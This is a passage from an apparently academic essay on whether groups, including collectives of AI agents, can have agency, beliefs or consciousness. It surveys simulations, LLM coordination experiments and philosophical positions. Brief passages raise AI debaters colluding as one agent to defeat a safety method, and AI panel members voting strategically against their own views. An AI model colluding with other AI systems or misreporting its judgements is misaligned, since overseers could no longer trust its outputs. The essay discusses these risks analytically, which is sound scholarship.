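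- the simple model keeps all the detail about the direct inputs to the group's decision, so different inputs never get the same summary;
- the members' mechanisms are independent, which means that each member keeps the same rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms.

Members whose rules never respond to anything cannot form a group whose rule does. The proof starts with any two contexts in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each context corresponds to some change in the detailed model. The members follow the same rules after both changes, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. Since the summary keeps all the detail about the inputs, the group also responds to them in the same way, so it fails the requirement for a non-trivial agent.

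The condition about detail matters because a coarse summary can make a group with fixed rules look responsive. Suppose a panel always approves large trials and rejects small ones, but the simple model records only that "a trial" came in. If trials become larger over the years, the panel will seem to have become more lenient, although its rules never changed.

Jørgensen and colleagues hope results like this could help with AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can see the weaknesses in both cases. The method could fail if the debaters started to work together as one agent. But it isn't obvious when language models meet the second condition. When an agent reads another member's message and changes its plan, one modeller may say it has adopted a new rule. Another may say it has followed one fixed rule, stored in its unchanging software, and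 only the input was new. If all the members' inputs appear in the simple model, the second description rules out a non-trivial group agent and the first does not. Applying the formal theory therefore requires an independent reason to prefer one description.

### A vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well the one-agent description works in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

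*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is the pollution of the citizen's own country, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens therefore benefit from a certain amount of local pollution, but they lose out if there is too much of it or if the world total is high.

The simple model replaces the citizens of each country with one agent that has a utility function of the same form. The researchers then reduced the citizens' taste for pollution by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the five countries' preferences. It learned from 1,000 sets of changes, and they tested it on 500 new ones. They ran the simulation with three voting rules:

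- *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG)*: citizens report their preferences, payments make it worth their while to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens;
- *median voting*: the country adopts the middle vote;
- *random dictator*: a random draw picks one citizen, whose preferences decide.

| Voting rule | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
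|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. The results fit the intuition that a country is more like an agent if its decisions reflect its citizens' preferences in a stable way.

The set-up guaranteed that the simple model would succeed for VCG. VCG adds up the citizens' utilities, and a sum of functions of this form has the same form, so a country under VCG is exactly the kind of agent the model assumes. The result for median voting is more informative because it was not guaranteed.

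The baseline is also easy to beat, because it always predicts that changes in preferences will have no effect. A better comparison would be with an equally flexible network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating the countries as agents. If that network predicted pollution just as well, treating the countries as agents would be adequate for prediction but unnecessary. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and don't make this comparison.

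Random dictatorship fails because a different citizen may decide each time. If the same citizen always decided, the country would fit the one-agent model exactly, because its utility function would be that citizen's. It would then count as an agent despite having no autonomy from that citizen. The same applies to a team of AI agents that always does what its lead agent concludes. So a group can pass the predictive test without having a mind of its own in List and Pettit's sense.

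### A guessing game for language models

The simulated citizens were simple formulas, but *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested groups of real language models for structure that the members don't have individually. Ten agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden number. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't talk to one another, see one another's guesses or find out how many players there were.

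The game is hard for agents that all think alike. If ten agents each guess 8 and the total is too low, all ten may move up to 9, and the total jumps from 80 to 90. They can reach 84 only if they guess different numbers, for example if six guess 8 and four guess 9. People who play this game tend to solve this by falling into different roles, with some reacting strongly to the feedback and others hardly at all.

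Riedl randomly varied the agents' instructions and ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the second, each agent also received a persona with a name, a job and a personality. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess.

His tests look for synergy, which is information that several sources provide only in combination. Suppose that two people each hold a card with a 0 or a 1 on it. Nobody can work out from one card whether the total is odd, but anyone who sees both cards can. One of Riedl's tests, the practical criterion, uses the score

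*I*(*V*ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

*V* is the group's error in a round, and *X*ₖ is how far agent *k*'s guess was from an equal share of the hidden number. *I* is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is positive if the group's error in one round provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each member's guess provides separately. This resembles the intentional stance because it measures whether describing the whole improves predictions.

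Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups individually passed this test at the usual threshold, which is fewer than the 5 per cent or so that a well-calibrated test would pass if no group had any structure. The pooled results were still highly significant in every condition. The evidence therefore supports a claim about such groups in general, but doesn't show which groups have the structure.

A second test measured whether two agents' guesses jointly predicted the pair's next guesses. In this test, 37 per cent of groups passed with the plain instructions, 44 per cent with personas, and 18 per cent with personas and the instruction to think about others. The guesses of three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error better than chance only in the last condition. The third agent added almost nothing to the best pair, so Riedl attributes the stability of these groups mainly to pairs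 of agents that had aligned with each other. Members of these groups also differed more consistently from one another than those in the other two conditions.

The groups in the three conditions didn't differ significantly in how often they found the number. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that members duplicate) predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better, which makes sense because the game requires agents to pursue the same total in different ways. The finding about synergy is somewhat fragile. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories instead of two and used a stricter comparison, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy.

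Riedl repeated the game with four other models. Groups running on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, found the number in at most 14 per cent of games, while groups running on the other three found it in between 51 and 75 per cent. Agents running on one of these three, Qwen3, often got stuck while reasoning. An agent told that 8 was too low and 9 too high would look for a whole number between them, because it did not account for the other players changing their guesses. Riedl had to add an instruction telling agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

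Other evidence suggests that testing one language model is a poor guide to what many will do together. Earlier work found that models playing a coordination game can develop a collective bias that none of them has alone. Flint et al. (2026) built on this work in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* and found that group size strongly affects the outcome.

None of this amounts to group agency yet. Riedl points out that similar structure appears in very simple systems, such as the spread of a contagion, and doesn't imply sophisticated thought. His agents had also each been told to help the group reach the number, so the group's goal was already in every member's instructions. The experiment shows that describing the members one by one can miss something about the group, but not that the missing part is a belief or a goal.

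### What a flock represents

A simulated flock of birds comes closer to having collective information about the outside world. Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, placed 100 simulated birds on a grid. Each bird could face in one of four directions and estimated its own heading from its neighbours' behaviour. The simulation used active inference, a theory on which an agent perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes. Kulveit finds this theory promising for hierarchical agency because it describes everything, including goals, as something like a belief.

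The birds gradually lined up into a flock. Maisto and colleagues identified a statistical boundary around it. Some birds served as the flock's senses, others acted on its surroundings, and the rest were inside the boundary. They take this boundary to mean that the flock is an agent in addition to the individual birds.

They then made a predator appear at a random place at step 5, before the birds had organised themselves, and again at step 35, when a large flock had formed. Birds that sensed it became stressed and moved at random, and the stress spread to their neighbours. The researchers asked how much an observer could learn from the birds' states about which quarter of the grid the predator was in. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and examined all 4,950 pairs of birds.

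On average, an individual bird's state carried no more information about the predator's location than expected by chance. Pairs of birds carried some, but only in combination, and the average was significant only for the second predator. Adjacent pairs jointly carried information about either predator. Pairs three or five squares apart did so only for the second, and pairs seven squares apart showed no such effect. The organised flock therefore spread information about the predator more widely than the disorganised birds did.

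The result is weaker than the paper's title, which suggests that the flock knows where the predator is. Maisto and colleagues measured pairs of birds, not the whole flock, and they measured what an outside observer could infer, which isn't the same as what the flock uses.

The best evidence that the flock uses information is that the second predator broke up the birds' alignment faster than the first, although stress spread by the same rule both times. Maisto and colleagues suggest that information may travel more efficiently through a flock. But the birds were still lining up when the first predator arrived, which could have hidden some of its effect, and a flock that scatters at random isn't obviously acting on knowledge of where the danger is. The researchers call the flock's knowledge implicit, as distinct from the explicit knowledge of people who have a model of what their group knows.

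### Whether prediction is enough for belief

The main objection to the predictive view is that a group can behave as if it had goals without believing anything. A river takes the easiest way down a mountain, and someone could predict its course by imagining that it wants to reach the sea. The formal theory can answer this example because the water follows the same physical rule in every context, which makes it at most a trivial agent. A harder problem for the theory is that beliefs and goals are easy to invent after the event.

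One reader of Kulveit's post proposed a simple model that shows how easily something can count as an agent on this view. An observer may ascribe a belief and a utility function to an agent if, given that belief, the agent's decision was the only one that maximised its expected utility. Suppose that two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each can count as an agent, because tossing makes sense for someone who believes that the other player will anticipate and exploit a definite choice. The pair cannot count as one agent, because no goal makes two random tosses better than every definite combination of heads and tails. The test therefore rules out some groups, but the example doesn't show that either player really has the belief that the observer ascribes to it.

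The formal theory in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* has the opposite problem, because its main version hardly mentions beliefs. It requires an agent to make the best response to its actual context. A group that is mistaken about how its actions lead to rewards may fail this test even if it acts sensibly given its mistake. The theory can allow for error with a different standard of rationality, and one version already includes an agent's beliefs about the goals of others. But the voting simulation used best responses, so it tested whether countries have stable goals, not whether they have beliefs that could be wrong. An epistemic agent needs such beliefs, because otherwise it would have nothing to revise.

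A defender of the intentional stance can reply that beliefs make a difference to prediction when they are false. If somebody walks to an empty cupboard to fetch tea, the walk is explained by their belief that there is tea in it, not by what the cupboard contains. We ascribe beliefs to other people on this kind of evidence, without inspecting their brains. If we could predict a collective's mistakes and corrections in the same way, it would be hard to say why its beliefs were any less real than a person's.

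Researchers could test whether an AI collective is an agent in this sense. Suppose a population of agents is looking for a new drug and keeps its findings in a shared store. A researcher inserts a false report that a compound is toxic. Someone who predicts from the facts will expect the agents to use the compound, while someone who predicts from the collective's supposed belief will expect them to avoid it. The researcher then adds a measurement that conflicts with the report. If the collective avoids the compound at first, then retests it, discards the report and starts using the compound, someone who ascribed the belief could have predicted both the mistake and its correction.

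A simpler explanation, that each agent read the store and formed its own belief about the compound, may be enough and has to be excluded first. To exclude it, the researcher would need a case in which the group's conclusion differs from that of most members, as can happen when a panel votes on the premises and infers the conclusion from those votes. If the collective then acted on its own conclusion, an observer who knew only what the members thought about that question would predict the wrong action. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

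Even if treating a collective as an agent predicts what it does, someone who knew every member's view on the premises, and the rule for combining them, could make the same predictions without mentioning a collective belief. A defender can reply that a brain scientist who knew enough could likewise predict what a person does without mentioning beliefs, and that nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs. This reply is persuasive if having beliefs means fitting a pattern that holds up when the facts and the evidence change, but it won't persuade someone who thinks people have beliefs for a reason unrelated to how well others can predict them.

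## The view that only individual minds hold beliefs

The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argues that people have beliefs because they have conscious minds, and that a company has no mind to hold them. On this view, someone who says that a company believes its product is safe is either speaking loosely or reporting what some of its people believe. Better organisation would make a group more effective, but its members would still be the only believers.

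### Where a company's acts begin

Velasquez first made his case in 1983 with an argument about action. A person who signs a letter starts the act by moving a hand they directly control. A company has no hand, so when it "signs" a contract, the act begins in an employee's body. Velasquez allows that a company shapes its members' intentions, but denies that any action starts with the company. Fourie considers this argument the strongest sustained objection to collective agency.

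The first of two theses in his later paper, *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), is that individual members are always causally responsible for whatever a company does. The paper cites newspaper reports about National Semiconductor, an American chip maker that pleaded guilty in 1984 over a scheme to fake tests. According to one report, two workers had tried to stop the cheating. Particular people faked the tests while others objected, and saying that "the company" faked them hides this difference.

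The second thesis is that only individual people have what Velasquez calls intrinsic intentionality, which means that their beliefs and purposes are literally in their conscious minds. Groups have only "as-if" intentionality, which observers ascribe to them. An ascription can be descriptive, drawing an analogy with people, as when a journalist writes that a firm wants to conquer Europe. It can also be prescriptive, setting out how to treat the group, as when the law treats a firm as if it had intended a fraud. Similarly, an engineer might say that the AI panel that reviewed the drug trial thinks the drug works, and a regulator might decide to treat the panel's verdicts as expert opinions. On Velasquez's view, neither ascription would give the panel a belief.

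The argument depends mostly on the second thesis. If an act belonged to whatever physically started it, a critic could trace the signature back to neurons in the employee's brain and conclude that people don't act either. Velasquez needs a reason to attribute the act to the person rather than the neurons, and consciousness is the obvious one.

He also thinks that a core argument for a separate corporate agent rests on an elementary mistake, which he connects with the fallacy of division, the error of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each part. A crowd can fill a stadium although no one person in it can, but we don't conclude that the crowd is an extra thing that takes up seats alongside the people. Likewise, a company may do what no employee does without being an extra agent. This comparison raises some doubt about List and Pettit's argument. Their panel accepts a conclusion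 that most of its reviewers reject, but a rule derives that conclusion from the reviewers' answers, much as the size of a crowd comes from the people in it.

### One event with several agents

If there are no group agents, individualists need to explain why so many true sentences seem to mention them. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig offers an explanation in two books, *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). He starts from an ambiguity. "Ann and Bob lifted a table" can mean either of two things:

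- for each person *x*, there is a lifting *e* such that *x* is an agent of *e*;
- there is a lifting *e* such that each person *x* is an agent of *e*.

"Ann and Bob lifted a table" can mean that each lifted a table or that they lifted one together. The two readings differ only in whether "each person" or "there is a lifting" comes first in the logical form, and neither refers to a third agent called Ann-and-Bob. Ludwig adds that doing something together on purpose also requires each person to intend to play a part in a plan they share.

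Companies are harder to explain, because often one person acts and the rest do nothing. Ludwig explains these cases through roles that people accept. A spokesperson's words count as the company's announcement because others have agreed to let someone in that role speak for them. Peter French thought the rules that set up such roles help make a company an agent, whereas Ludwig sees them as a way for some people to act on behalf of others.

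His analysis works well for what AI collectives do. When Anthropic's research team produces a report, the lead agent, the subagents and the citation agent all contribute to a single event of producing it, and no further author is necessary. It is less clear how to extend this to belief, because believing that a drug works can't be divided into parts for different agents to do. On the panel of three, two members reject the conclusion, so the three have no common belief in it.

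An individualist can reply that the members of a human committee merely agree to treat the result as the committee's answer, just as a lawyer can present a client's case without believing it. But the members of the AI panel may never learn the result. In that case, only the people or systems that use the result can accept it.

### Spiegel's challenge to List and Pettit

Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, argues against List and Pettit and proposes an evolutionary account instead. She draws on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that early humans learned to pursue common goals about two million years ago, when they had to hunt together or starve. He thinks that people then developed shared conventions that let strangers cooperate around 150,000 years ago, when groups became too large for everyone to know everyone else. Chimpanzees also coordinate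 when they hunt monkeys, but each seems to want the monkey for itself, since each tries to grab the whole catch afterwards. Human hunters differ from chimpanzees in what each individual intends and expects of the others. Tomasello sometimes calls the result a "we", but Spiegel treats this as shorthand for these individual intentions and expectations.

She thinks that a group exists in this sense only if all its members want, at least tacitly, to belong to it. People who run to the same shelter in a storm don't qualify, because each is only trying to stay dry. Many AI collectives would also fail this test. Two agents that keep editing the same web page are like the people in the shelter, and it is doubtful whether a subagent wants to belong to anything.

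Spiegel examines three arguments for real group agents. The first is that social scientists can often explain more with a simpler account if they treat a group as one agent. She answers that treating it this way is only a convenience. The gas laws are simpler than a description of every particle, but physicists can reduce them to the statistics of the particles. The example may help List and Pettit as much as it helps her, because nobody concludes from the reduction that gases have no temperature. The example does support the narrower claim that a gas isn't an extra thing beyond its particles, and that may be all an individualist needs.

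The second argument relies on supervenience, a relation in which one set of facts cannot change without a change in another. List and Pettit think that a group whose attitudes depend on its members in this way can still have a mind of its own. Spiegel objects that they have assumed what they need to prove, because saying how group minds depend on individual minds is no evidence that group minds exist. When majority voting produces a contradiction, one could say that the members have failed to form a group, or relax the conditions on the voting rule until they can agree.

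This is a fair criticism of the step from supervenience to existence. But List and Pettit also relax the conditions when they adopt the premise-based rule, and a company that uses the rule does go on to act. It would be strange to say that Pettit's worker-owned firm had failed to form a group on the day it installed its protection against electrocution. It is still disputed whether the rule's output is a judgement or only a result that people have agreed to act on.

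List and Pettit support their reading with an analogy. Psychologists understand people by ignoring the details of their neurons, so observers may understand groups by ignoring the details of their members. Spiegel's best argument is her reply that we have independent signs of something mental to explain in people, whereas she sees none in groups. Those signs are why the relation between mind and brain is a problem at all. Each of us is aware of having thoughts before we learn anything about neurons, but nobody is aware of a company's thoughts in that way.

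The third argument is that law and morality must hold groups responsible when nobody can identify the guilty individuals. Spiegel considers the penalty of about five billion dollars that American regulators imposed on Facebook after Cambridge Analytica collected data on some 87 million users. The penalty was formally against the company, but she points out that its costs could fall on employees or investors who knew nothing about it. Whether such penalties are fair or effective is an empirical question, and even a useful penalty would be poor evidence that Facebook has beliefs.

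Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that analysing how individuals interact inside groups undermines the case for real group agents. The three reviewers from the earlier example illustrate what such an analysis may reveal. Under the premise-based rule, their panel declares the result established, although B thinks it isn't. B accepts the data, but because C rejects them, B can make the panel reject the result by voting against the data too. Somebody who treats the panel as a single mind would see it change its view of the data for no reason, while somebody who looks at the members would see that B voted strategically. AI agents with a stake in the outcome could vote in the same way, so a panel's record of judgements may be a poor guide to what its members, or the panel itself, take to be true.

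### Pettit's answer to the charge of fiction

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of the claim that group agents are fictions. On the expressive version, talk of group agents is metaphorical. On the pragmatic version, the agency is real but belongs primarily to some individual or set of individuals. On the theoretical version, a theory of the social world can do without group agents.

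Pettit's work on the discursive dilemma can be used to answer each version. Against the expressive version, he can point out that people expect a political party to resolve its contradictions, whereas no one who calls the sea angry asks it to reconcile today's anger with yesterday's calm. This makes it hard to believe that all talk of group beliefs is metaphor, but Velasquez could still say that it is prescriptive, since people can make demands on something they have merely agreed to treat as an agent.

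The reply to the pragmatic version is the most convincing. If a company's intention belonged to somebody else, we should be able to say who. In the worker-owned firm, no employee intended the pay sacrifice before the firm decided on it. An individualist can say that the employees jointly produced the decision, but producing it isn't the same as holding it. The reply works only for groups whose judgements can differ from their members' in this way, so the pragmatic version is correct about an AI team whose lead agent decides what the report concludes.

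Pettit's argument is weakest against the theoretical version, because an observer can work out the panel's verdict from the members' answers and the voting rule. In a company with thousands of employees this is impossible in practice, which gives Pettit a good reason to keep treating the group as an agent. In AI collectives, however, engineers can often record every message. The messages may still be hard to interpret, but a complete record removes one of the practical obstacles that make group agents seem indispensable in explaining human groups.

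### When the members may not believe anything either

An individualist who denies that a company believes its product is safe can usually point to an engineer or manager who does. A collective made up only of AI agents may have no member who holds the belief. Fourie reports a distinction by the philosopher Luciano Floridi that explains why. On the standard view, an agent needs mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that cause its actions. On the non-standard view, agency comes in degrees and depends on how a system interacts with its surroundings, acts independently and adapts. An AI agent could therefore have a high degree of agency on the non-standard view without having any beliefs.

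Suppose that belief requires a conscious mind and that language models aren't conscious. Then when reviewer A reports that the data are sound, A has only an as-if belief, and the same goes for B and C. The individualist can still deny that the panel believes its conclusion, but can no longer give the usual explanation that the real beliefs belong to the members.

One response is to look for believers among the people around the system. This is reasonable when an engineer has already reached a view and uses a panel of AI agents to present it. It doesn't work for the list of company directors, because neither the user nor Anthropic's engineers had any view about who sat on a given board before the report arrived. Velasquez's first thesis faces a similar difficulty, because the people who started the system bear some causal responsibility for what it does but aren't members of it, and they may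 not have intended any particular step.

Another response is to accept that nothing in the system believes anything until a person reads the report. A thermometer can be accurate without believing that the room is cold, and the same could be true of a research team made of software. This position is consistent, and someone who shares Velasquez's standard should probably take it. But it implies that a single AI agent that checks its sources for an hour is no closer to having a belief than sixty agents that check one another, so it rules out AI collectives as knowers only because they are AI.

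The individualist could instead drop the demand for consciousness and say that an AI agent believes something if it stores the information, revises it in response to evidence and uses it to act. But a collective might do these things too. It could still matter that a single model processes its information together, whereas a collective's information may be scattered across messages that no member has read. Such scattering would be a good reason to doubt that a particular collective has beliefs. But this reason concerns how the collective is organised, so List could accept it without giving up his theory.

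It isn't clear what counts as an individual in a group of AI systems. People can be counted by their bodies, but the sixty subagents in the Riemann run were instances working under a single Claude model. The individual might be the model, which many users share, or one running instance of it, or that instance together with its tools and notes. If it is the model, a team of agents that all run on the same model may contain only one individual. An individualist who wants to reduce a group to its members has to settle this first, and the human cases give little guidance.

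This argument shows only that an individualist cannot assume that the members of an AI collective have beliefs while the collective merely seems to. It doesn't prove that the collective has beliefs. Combining as-if beliefs with a voting rule doesn't make them real, and the collective and its members could all lack beliefs.

### Whether a group could have experiences

A group could meet Velasquez's standard if it were conscious. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that materialists should take this possibility seriously. Materialists here are those who think that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised, with no immaterial soul involved.

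Schwitzgebel argues from two imaginary alien species. The first are squid-like animals that think with nodes in their thousand tentacles. They can detach the tentacles and keep thinking, because the nodes communicate by light. They talk, make art and write philosophy as we do, so he thinks it would be prejudice to deny that they are conscious just because their parts don't touch. The second look like mammoths but have ten million insects in place of neurons. The mammoth understands Shakespeare, though none of its insects does. A materialist who agrees that both aliens are conscious has accepted that a conscious being can consist of scattered parts, and that those parts can be animals.

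He then compares the United States with a brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in total. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with an eye that contains about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If only one part in 300 of what these cells receive counts as information from other people, the total is

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴.

Schwitzgebel doesn't think exchanging a lot of information is enough for consciousness, since a huge download isn't conscious. But the United States also pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself. Its army goes around mountains, its census counts its people and its diplomats report its positions. He argues that it does these things at least as intelligently as a rabbit, which most materialists consider conscious. His conclusion depends on materialism being true, so a reader could instead take it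 as a reason to doubt materialism.

Some theories block the conclusion by ruling out the possibility that one conscious being could contain others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that a creature that feels pain has no parts that feel pain separately. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi holds that consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates, and that when one such system contains another, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. Schwitzgebel argues that this has a strange consequence. If a country held large and complicated enough elections, one more postal ballot could make the country integrate more information than any voter does, which would make every voter unconscious without changing how they behaved.

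Putnam's rule implies that a company can't be conscious, because its employees are. But if AI agents aren't conscious, the rule allows a collective of them to be, just as it allows a brain to be conscious when its neurons aren't. Someone who denies that AI agents are conscious therefore needs a different argument to show that the collective isn't conscious either.

François Kammerer's *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015) proposes a different principle for excluding such groups. Schwitzgebel replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle is ad hoc, may not exclude actual groups of people, and makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members.

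Another objection is stronger against AI collectives than against countries. Fred Dretske suggested in correspondence with Schwitzgebel that a conscious being's representations cannot depend on what others take them to mean. A column of mercury doesn't become conscious because we call it a thermometer. Schwitzgebel answered that the people who give meaning to a country's representations are parts of the country. The people who give an AI collective's words their meaning may all be outside the collective, so this answer may not apply.

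The other objection, which David Chalmers raised without endorsing, is that a country may lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from how they interact. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with a mammoth whose hump contains two small people who talk to each other and steer. It would be reasonable to deny that the mammoth has a mind in addition to theirs. Anthropic's team of research agents looks much like this mammoth, because each subagent can already search, read and summarise by itself, and the team mainly divides the work. A population of thousands of agents could be different, but only if its abilities depended much more on how the agents interacted.

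List accepts that groups can be agents but doubts that they have experiences. His tentative argument in *What Is It Like to Be a Group Agent?* (2018) draws on Tononi's theory. People in an organisation exchange far less information than the parts of each person's brain do, so the organisation is much less integrated than its members. On that theory, the members are conscious and the organisation isn't. The subagents in Anthropic's 2025 system exchanged no information directly, so the same reasoning gives little support to the idea that the team has experiences. However, engineers could connect agents far more closely than speech connects people, and the group might then no longer be less integrated than its members.

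If Schwitzgebel is right, a materialist who thinks belief requires consciousness cannot rule out beliefs in an AI collective merely because it is a group or its parts are separate. The collective would still need the complexity, goals and self-monitoring that he finds in the United States. If List is right, an AI collective is probably no more conscious than a company, but it can still have beliefs, because he doesn't think beliefs require experience. Velasquez would agree that such a collective has no experiences, but would conclude that it has no beliefs either.

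Ordinary beliefs give List some support. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, although they aren't conscious of anything. Velasquez could answer that the sleeper, unlike a company, has a mind that can bring the belief to consciousness on waking. This keeps the link between belief and consciousness, but it changes the requirement from having an experience to being able to have one. It also doesn't explain why that ability should matter to whether a system has weighed the evidence and would change its answer if the evidence changed.

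## The view that an agent must maintain itself

Enactivists explain minds through the activity of living bodies. They regard a bacterium as an agent, even if it has no beliefs or experiences, because it produces and sustains its own organisation and its goals come from its need to do so. On this view, an AI collective could reason well and still not be an agent if people had to keep it running.

### Three conditions taken from living things

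Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use three conditions that Barandiaran had proposed with two colleagues in 2009. They treat each condition as necessary for agency and the three together as sufficient:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so separates itself from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism makes its own parts, including the membrane around them.
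- *Normativity*: what the system needs in order to exist determines what is good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it feeds the metabolism, and a poison that damages the membrane is bad, whatever an observer thinks.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system actively regulates its exchange with its environment according to those norms. A bacterium that swims towards sugar does this. A hospital patient whom a nurse moves may benefit from the movement, but it isn't the patient's action.

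Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and meet the third only in part. A model relies on people to build and repair it. It also isn't clear whether the system would be the text, the mathematical operations that transform it, the hardware underneath, or something else. A model doesn't risk breaking down if it answers badly, and engineers chose the measure of error that shaped it in training. It partly meets the third condition because, although it needs a prompt to start, it also responds to its own earlier output, and engineers can add memory, planning and tools that let it redirect its work to some extent.

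Some of their evidence is out of date. They examined systems up to mid-2025 and wrote that models never realise they have made a mistake unless somebody prompts them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) describes models that learn in training to backtrack from dead ends and try another approach. This makes it easier to argue that models meet the third condition, but it doesn't help with the other two, since a model that corrects its own proof still has nothing to lose if the proof is wrong.

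These conclusions concern single models. A group might meet conditions that its members don't meet, just as a cell is alive even though none of its molecules are.

### When a group is one individual

*What kinds of groups are group agents?* (Lewis-Martin, 2022) applies the individuality condition to groups. A group is an individual if its constituent processes produce and sustain one another and the group runs down or fails when any of them stops.

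Enactivists call the first requirement operational closure. If process A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A, the three form a closed loop, as a plant's roots, stem and leaves do. The plant also needs sunlight, but the sun isn't part of the plant, because the plant does nothing to sustain it. Lewis-Martin likewise places a business's customers outside the business. The second requirement, precariousness, excludes things like crystals, which persist without doing anything once they have formed.

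Suppose John and Jane agree to paint their house together. If John injures himself, Jane can carry on, so her painting doesn't depend on his and the pair isn't a group agent. Now suppose they start a painting company in which John finds the work and Jane does it. If John stops, Jane soon has nothing to paint, and if Jane stops, nobody does the work John has booked. Either way, the company fails unless it finds a replacement. The company can still count as a group agent even though John and Jane are replaceable, because the two roles depend on each other whoever fills them.

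On this view, a group that lasts only a few minutes can also be an agent. List and Pettit deny that bathers who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer are a group agent, because the bathers lack a single system of belief and desire. Lewis-Martin disagrees, arguing that the chain breaks if somebody in the middle fails and that agents of different kinds can last for very different lengths of time.

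These verdicts depend on how someone describes the processes. Jane can paint alone, but painting with John requires John. Likewise, a bather can stand in the water alone, but holding a place in the chain requires the other bathers. If holding a place in the chain counts as a process that needs the other members, painting together seems to count too. This is a problem for Lewis-Martin, who wants a test that doesn't depend on an observer's choices.

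### A team, a firm and a collective that pays its own way

Anthropic's team of research agents lasts for a single run. During that run, planning and searching sustain each other, because the subagents need the lead agent's instructions and it needs their findings. The citation agent is outside this loop, because it works on the finished report and returns nothing the others need. If the lead agent stopped, no new searches would start and the work would soon end. If the subagents stopped, the lead agent might be able to search by itself, though less effectively. The team therefore comes fairly close to passing Lewis-Martin's test, and lasting only one run doesn't count against it.

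The team does worse on normativity. It ends when it succeeds, and an incomplete list of directors is bad for the user but not for the team. The human chain also ends when it succeeds, yet Lewis-Martin treats saving the swimmer as the chain's own goal. By that standard, finishing the report could be the team's own goal. Barandiaran and Almendros are stricter and require a system's norms to come from what it needs to keep existing. The team clearly fails this requirement, and the chain probably does too.

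A firm that replaces its staff does much better. Its sales pay the staff, who make what it sells and recruit successors for those who leave. Lewis-Martin points out that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died, because he had only served a function in the company. A firm that can't pay its bills will fail, so losses are bad for the firm itself, and it can respond by changing its prices or products. Such a firm meets all three conditions if self-maintenance doesn't have to be chemical.

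An AI collective could test software for paying customers. Some members would run the tests, others would spend the income on the computing that keeps all of them running, and others would find and replace members that work badly. If the tests stopped, the money would run out and then the computing would too, so the loop would be closed and precarious. Running out of money would be bad for the collective whatever its makers thought, and it could avoid this by looking for better-paid work. The collective seems to meet the three conditions about as well as the firm does, even if none of its members meets them.

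Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", that comes closest to a design for such a collective. AI systems would run it, and it could own money and computing resources and make contracts in its own name. A secure digital certificate would identify which acts were the A-corp's own. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to run out of resources and "die", leaving those that pursue coherent goals. They want to make AI systems answerable to the law, and don't claim that an A-corp would meet the enactive conditions. An A-corp would also have human owners, and if one of them always covered its losses, its survival would no longer depend on its own activity.

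Even a collective that sustained itself might be a poor judge of evidence. If it sold software tests to customers who couldn't tell careful tests from careless ones, careless tests may help it survive because they cost less. Customers of a collective that sold weather forecasts, by contrast, could see when it was wrong. Self-maintenance therefore gives a collective a reason to respond to evidence only where its mistakes threaten its survival.

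### A thousand runs of one model

If one language model is running in a thousand separate conversations, counting machines doesn't settle how many individuals there are. One chip can process many conversations at once, and successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares other candidates for the individual, which give very different totals.

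| What counts as one individual | Individuals in a thousand conversations |
|---|---|
| The model | one |
| The model as it runs in one conversation (a virtual instance) | a thousand |
| The sequence of virtual instances in one conversation, even if the model changes (a thread) | a thousand |
| A part of a virtual instance with one stable character, or persona | at least a thousand |
| The mechanisms in a model that produce one persona, wherever they run | one per persona |

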